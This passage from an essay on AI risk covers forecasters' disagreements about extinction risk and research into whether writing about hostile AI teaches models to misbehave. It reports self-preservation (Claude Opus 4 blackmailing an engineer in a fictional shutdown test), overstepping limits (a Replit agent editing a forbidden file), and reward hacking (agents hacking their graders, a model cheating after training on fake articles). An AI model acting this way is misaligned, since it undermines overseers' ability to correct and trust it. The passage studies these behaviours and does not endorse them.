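| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Most people who have studied alignment carefully agree on a solution in principle | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
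| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |

An agreed solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry, but it would make no difference to the median sceptic, who had never thought alignment was the main obstacle to survival. Some popular topics were poor cruxes for both groups. The median participant in either group wouldn't change their estimate at all if the US economy grew by 4% a year, or if the US government required developers to test AI systems before release.

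### The best question they shared

The question most likely to narrow the groups' disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues work through its effect on two participants, whom they call Yael and Blake.

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap |
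|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the answer | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 19.4% | 0.20% | 19.2 points |

Yael thought the evaluators had a 31.5% chance of finding these abilities, and Blake thought they had a 15% chance. Combining the two gives about 22.2%. At that probability, the expected gap between Yael and Blake once they learn the answer is about 21.7 percentage points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, learning the answer should close 5.35% of the disagreement.

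Yael and Blake would move closer together only if the evaluators didn't find these abilities. If the evaluators found them, Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would, so they would disagree more. The small average narrowing of the gap comes entirely from giving Blake's doubts some weight. With Yael's probability of 31.5%, the average gap would stay at 22.7 points, because she can't expect to change her mind on average.

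In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that no single question is likely to settle such a large disagreement, because if people had such a question, they would already disagree less. The answers to several questions together might do more, but the institute didn't ask participants how they would respond to combinations of events.

These estimates are also unstable. The institute asked twice about two disasters in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. When concerned participants spent ten minutes answering, their median risk of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37%. When they spent an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without the disasters. One of them thought extinction would then be 90% likely, and another thought 6%. If 50 more minutes can change whether a disaster raises or lowers the estimated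 risk, the exact value of a crux isn't very reliable.

### A thousand years instead of a century

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

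The institute also asked about a wider set of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When AI first causes severe harm | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group put the chance of severe harm within 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. (The rows are separate medians, so they needn't add up to 100%.) 80,000 Hours' newsletter about the project, *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), singled out the sceptics' surprisingly high long-run estimate.

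Sceptics gave several reasons for expecting danger to arrive slowly. Even if AI could do most mental work, some important tasks might still need people, as self-driving cars have shown. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and without them it would be harder for an AI to control physical resources. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic put the chance of either happening by 2100 at about 20%, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

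Although their estimates were closer, the groups were still predicting different futures. The concerned group saw a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, while the sceptics saw a 0.02% chance. The sceptics were slightly more worried than the concerned group about people misusing AI in ways that greatly reduced well-being. Several sceptics objected to that label, which is misleading for someone who expects AI to do severe harm eventually. One said that a 1% risk of extinction was already high, and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

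### Different starting points

Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions based on theory often fail. Concerned participants pointed to the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected people to fare badly against a more intelligent rival. They also trusted arguments with several theoretical steps more than the sceptics did.

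A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that, when estimating the risk, sceptics tend to list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants list everything that must go right for it to survive. Suppose, with invented figures, that extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 30% chance. The risk is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If survival instead requires five independent successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is about 33% and the risk is about 67%.

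Neither calculation makes an extreme assumption about any one step, but the second risk is more than 270 times the first. A long list of conditions makes the outcome that requires them look unlikely, so the result depends mostly on which outcome someone treats as the default. Rosenberg and colleagues couldn't say why people choose different defaults, but they suggest that knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives may all contribute. For instance, sceptics worked longer and met more deadlines, which might mean they were more conscientious, though trained forecasters may just be more used to this kind of exercise.

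### Waiting for one's own side

The most suspicious result is that participants trusted their own side. Of all the questions that would be answered by 2030, the one that mattered most to each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

| Question | Share of uncertainty removed for the concerned | Share removed for sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will leading alignment researchers halve their estimates? | 2.43% | 0% |
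| Will superforecasters become much more worried? | 0.43% | 1.15% |

The alignment researchers were Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they would not change their views if three of these five became much less worried. One said of such a change, "if they don't convince me now, I am not sure I should be updating". The answer to this question would probably move the groups further apart, because the researchers would most likely not halve their estimates, and that would make the concerned group more worried without affecting most sceptics.

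Conformity could explain these answers. A sceptic may want to agree with other superforecasters because he values their respect. But he may also trust them to change their minds only when they have good evidence. If they suddenly became worried, he could reasonably infer that something alarming had happened, even before he knew what. Rosenberg and colleagues call the first normative influence and the second informational influence. They think the second is more likely here, but their study can't separate the two.

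An experiment could test whether peers' opinions influence people only as a sign of evidence they haven't seen. Researchers could show participants all the evidence that had changed their peers' minds, and tell a randomly chosen subset of participants that it had. If peers' opinions matter only as a sign of hidden evidence, learning about them should then make much less difference. Researchers could also compare the estimates people give in private with those they give in front of their peers. A difference would suggest that people were conforming at least in public.

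Motivated reasoning might enter earlier, when people decide whom to trust. A sceptic can distrust alignment researchers because their careers depend on AI being dangerous, and a concerned participant can distrust superforecasters because few of them have studied AI. Both reasons are respectable, but they also make it convenient to ignore the other side. Trusting a peer is sensible only if that peer has looked at evidence from outside the group, which is also true of deference inside the AI safety community.

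Rosenberg and colleagues cite Kunda's work when they discuss why so much debate barely changed participants' views. But they didn't measure what participants wanted to be true, or what participants stood to lose by changing their minds, so motivated reasoning is one of several possible explanations. The small movement between the groups isn't evidence for it, since honest people with different priors can stay far apart, as Ann and Ben did in the earlier example.

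### How the forecasts turned out

The tournament partly tests both groups' judgement, because 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group gave to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
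|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Experts had expected AI to reach the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, but it did so in July 2025. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

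This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about how fast AI will improve. Their low estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 depend partly on their expectation that AI will take centuries to overtake humanity, so somebody who relied on them should become somewhat more worried. It is weaker evidence about whether a very capable AI would want to kill everyone or be able to. Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the institute found no significant link between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

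The errors also give some evidence about motive. Worry does not seem to have made the experts exaggerate AI progress, because they predicted too little of it. Both groups were too hopeful about green technology. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Wishful thinking could explain why both groups expected a welcome technology too early and a frightening one too late. However, superforecasters underestimated AI most, although they feared it less and so had less reason for wishful thinking. Software also tends to spread faster than industrial machinery, which could explain both errors without any motive.

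In 2026 the institute said recent test results suggested that the median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. People surprised in 2025 had apparently not adjusted enough, though an honest forecaster can also lag behind a trend that keeps speeding up.

### Whether anyone updated as promised

The question about dangerous capabilities stays open until 31 December 2030. The escapes and attacks of 2026 made a positive answer more likely, but breaking out of a test doesn't settle the question, because an evaluator must conclude that AI has all three abilities. Participants may also disagree about what a positive answer means. A sceptic called James pointed out in advance that the abilities might be very weak, that a positive answer didn't require an AI to harm anyone, and that the discovery would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. Some concerned participants similarly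 said they would be reassured if evaluators caught the danger so early.

The project provided one early test of whether people can predict how they will change their minds, and the concerned participants did poorly. Most of them said that particular government policies would make little difference to their estimates. Yet during the same two months, three of them lowered their estimates because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. One possible reason is that their forecasts were about single policies, while their estimates changed in response to a broad shift in attitudes.

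Anyone can check the participants' future opinions against their conditional forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* files list under aliases. The institute could ask the same 22 people now, rather than waiting until 2030, what they think about AI risk and which events changed their minds. The median sceptic forecast a risk of 1%, ten times the earlier estimate, if evaluators report the dangerous capabilities. A sceptic who made that forecast but stayed at 0.1% after such a report might have a good reason, but would have to explain what had changed since 2023.

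## Whether writing about dangerous AI makes AI dangerous

Forecasts of disaster usually affect the future by changing what people do. They might also change what AI does, if language models learn hostile behaviour from reading such forecasts in their training text. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, raised this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). He thought it would be darkly ironic if fear of evil AI had helped to create it, so he wanted AI companies to act quickly if tests confirmed the effect.

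### From story to behaviour

The proposed mechanism starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next piece of text. To do this well, it has to learn how different kinds of characters behave. For example, a model trained on thousands of crime novels will predict that a cornered murderer lies to the police. The same model will also have trained on novels, film plots and safety papers in which an AI deceives its operators to avoid being shut down.

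Developers tell the model that it is an AI assistant, and what it writes next depends partly on what it has learned about AIs. If it comes across a plan to shut it down, the most likely continuation may be a lie, even if the model does not hate people or want power. In a chat window the lie is only text, but a model that can send emails and run programs acts on what it writes.

When Turner wrote his essay, the main evidence came from training models on additional documents after pretraining. In an Anthropic experiment by Hu and colleagues, which AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls the clearest example, one version of Claude was trained on fake articles about how Claude constantly cheats to get high scores, and another on fake articles about how it never does. The first version cheated more on a difficult task. A model can therefore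 pick up a habit from descriptions of it, but these articles named Claude and were concentrated in the training data. A commenter on Turner's essay said the interesting question was whether the effect would stay strong if such text were scattered through the pretraining data. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner calling the idea still "pretty hypothetical".

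### The same model with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents about AI and about hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the text. They trained the remaining models on ordinary text plus documents that other AI systems had written for the experiment, in the style of news articles, research papers, lectures or science fiction. In these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and does either the right thing or the wrong thing. The documents made up about 1% of the text when the researchers added them throughout training.

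The test had 4,174 multiple-choice questions, each offering one aligned action and one misaligned action. The misalignment rate is how often a model picks the misaligned one. In a question based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor, and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Tice and colleagues asked each question in eight formats, including both orders of the answers, because small models often favour whichever answer comes first. They wrote documents for the scenarios in 2,671 questions and kept back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over to new situations.

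| Training text about AI | Covered scenarios | New scenarios | Covered scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned documents added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned documents added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

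For the last column, the researchers also told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

The aligned documents cut the rate from 45% to 9% and worked almost as well on new scenarios. Misaligned documents spread throughout training raised the rate by only six percentage points and made no difference on new scenarios. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

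The timing of the misaligned documents mattered more than their quantity. Adding them only in the last stage of training raised the rate to 74%, even though this used about a tenth as many tokens.

Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Aligned documents at the end of training had lowered the rate by 44 points, and a little over half of that reduction remained after post-training. Misaligned documents at the end had raised it by 29 points, of which about nine remained.

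Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout ended up safer than the ordinary one (21% against 34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, though they don't claim to understand the result. If they are right, warnings about AI could even do some good, because they too are spread throughout the training data rather than concentrated at the end.

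### What it means for ordinary warnings

The experiment doesn't measure the effect of essays by people like Yudkowsky. It used about 2,800 documents of each kind for each covered question, all describing what an AI did in a similar situation. An ordinary essay about AI risk is much less focused, and usually explains why the bad outcome would be bad.

The experiment's closest test of real writing was removing text about AI from the training data, which lowered the misalignment rate by 14 percentage points before post-training and by about six afterwards. The removed text included science fiction and news as well as safety papers, so their separate effects are unknown.

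Tice and colleagues also measured which of two written answers the models favoured, which is very different from how they would act, because models this small can't carry out long tasks. The post-training was fairly light too, and its safety examples were mostly about users asking for harmful things, not AI systems seeking power. Two public models of similar size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, scored about 8% and 13% on the same test without any of the added documents. They differ from the experimental models in many ways, but their scores suggest that good ordinary training can achieve much the same result.

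### Whether later training wins

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had argued before these results that pretraining influences a model's values only slightly. After pretraining, developers reward the model for helpful and honest answers, then have it practise on mathematics, coding and other problems with checkable solutions. The group thought both stages mattered more than anything on the internet. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, rather than like the Terminator. In Hu's experiment, cheating fell steeply after any post-training that addressed the model's behaviour.

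The group expected practice on hard problems to become more important and to create a different danger. A model rewarded only for finishing tasks may come to treat rules as obstacles. At the software company Replit, for example, an AI agent kept inventing ways to edit a file it had been told not to edit. The OpenAI agents that tried to hack their own grading program in 2026 seem more like the Replit agent than like the AIs in science fiction.

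The results from *Alignment Pretraining* count against the strongest form of this argument, that post-training erases the effects of earlier training. They don't refute the rest of it, because Tice and colleagues left out the practice stage that AI Futures Project expects to matter most.

Reports on larger models give mixed evidence. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of trials of a fictional test. The longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), attributes such behaviour to pretraining rather than to accidental rewards from Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so a model working by itself with email and other tools fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Claude Sonnet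 4, for instance, behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A reader of AI Futures Project's post had raised the same objection, that a model reverts to the characters it learned earlier in situations that post-training doesn't cover.

Anthropic then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In another, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

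That still doesn't show that hostile fiction caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say only that science fiction is the most likely source of the model's expectations about AI, and they don't report removing it to see what changed. Positive stories might help even if hostile ones weren't the cause. A small set of chats in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas also cut misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 3% or less. This supports the AI Futures Project's view that post-training can fix such a fault, at least once developers know where the gap is.

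*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that values learned from documents can be fragile. It tested models of up to 110 billion parameters in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One model trained on 190 million tokens about a charter for sharing out the work fairly, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so testers who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

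Baines and colleagues also cite a March 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear after reasoning training. If the effects of good documents disappear this easily, those of bad ones probably do too. However, even 190 million tokens about an invented trading world may be easier to override than decades of stories about AI spread throughout pretraining. AI Futures Project is probably right about the situations that post-training covers but too confident about the rest, and no company can cover every situation.

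### A prophecy that nobody has to believe

*Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a forum discussion, lists this mechanism alongside human ones such as races between developers. The human ones all depend on belief. Merton's depositors ruined their bank because they believed the rumour, and people abandon safety work or join a race because of what they expect. But a model can learn from a story that everyone knows is fiction. Anthropic's stories about good AIs worked even though they were obviously made up.

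An author's intentions may not help much either. An article arguing that AI must never deceive people has to describe AI deceiving people, and Baines and colleagues mention research showing that models learn imperfectly from documents that contain negations. It also makes no difference whether the author reasoned honestly, since a careful forecast and a biased one could have the same effect on a model if they describe the same behaviour.

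The mechanism is an unusual kind of self-fulfilling expectation, because the text can make a model dangerous even if nobody expects AI to be dangerous. It is also much easier to study than whether companies would have raced less without the warnings, since nobody can rerun the past few years. Researchers can train two models that differ only in their training text, at a cost of roughly $35,000 each for models as small as the ones in *Alignment Pretraining*.

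### Changing the data or silencing the authors

If the effect turns out to be large, developers can counter it by adding aligned documents, with a fairly small loss of general ability. Doing so lowered the models' average score on seven tests of that ability by two to four percentage points. Developers can add the documents near the end of pretraining, so they needn't start again.

Adding good examples worked better than filtering out bad ones, perhaps because filtering leaves a model with few examples of how an AI might act in high-stakes situations. The type of example matters too. Tice and colleagues had little success with general fiction, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, although Anthropic's stories helped its larger models. Filtering may still be worthwhile for some technical material. A detailed account of how developers monitor a model's reasoning,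 for example, could help the model work out when someone is watching.

Another response would be to ask researchers to stop publishing warnings. Turner didn't want this, and thought self-censorship would make no difference among the trillions of other training tokens. AI Futures Project likewise called its own writing "a drop in the ocean". A rough calculation supports them. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of misaligned documents at the end of training, equivalent to 100,000 essays of 5,000 tokens each. These documents raised the misalignment rate after post-training by about nine percentage points. If each essay contributed equally, one essay would account for less than a ten-thousandth of a point, even though the documents were written to match the test and placed where they had the most influence.

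This should reassure an individual author, but the genre as a whole could still matter, since 100,000 negligible contributions can add up. Even so, it would be a poor remedy for researchers to stop writing about dangerous AI, because old films and novels would remain in the training data. A developer can filter out all the troubling documents at once, including the old ones.

Not writing about dangerous AI would also suppress evidence. Anthropic's original report on blackmail describes AI systems behaving terribly, so a cautious author might have withheld it. By publishing it, Anthropic let outsiders know that models from many developers behaved this way. If researchers published only reassuring results, anyone trying to judge the danger would see a biased sample. Withholding unwelcome findings because of what they might lead to is close to motivated reasoning, even if the motive is to protect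 the public.

Both sides of this argument have an interest in the answer. AI Futures Project writes frightening scenarios for a living, so it has a reason to conclude that they do no harm, while people who already dislike such warnings have a reason to conclude that they do. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* feared that these people would use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" and claim that the real problem was the pessimists' speculation. AI Futures Project pointed out that anyone who sincerely thinks the text is dangerous should be pressing AI companies to filter it or to add better examples. Someone who only asks the pessimists to be quiet probably has another motive.

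Authors can take some precautions without withholding anything. Another commenter suggested that websites discussing misalignment should try to block the programs that collect training data, but admitted that no method is foolproof. An expert told AI Futures Project that reports naming a particular model may be riskier than stories about AI in general, because a later model might identify with the named one. Researchers could label such reports so that developers can leave them out of training data and people can still read them.
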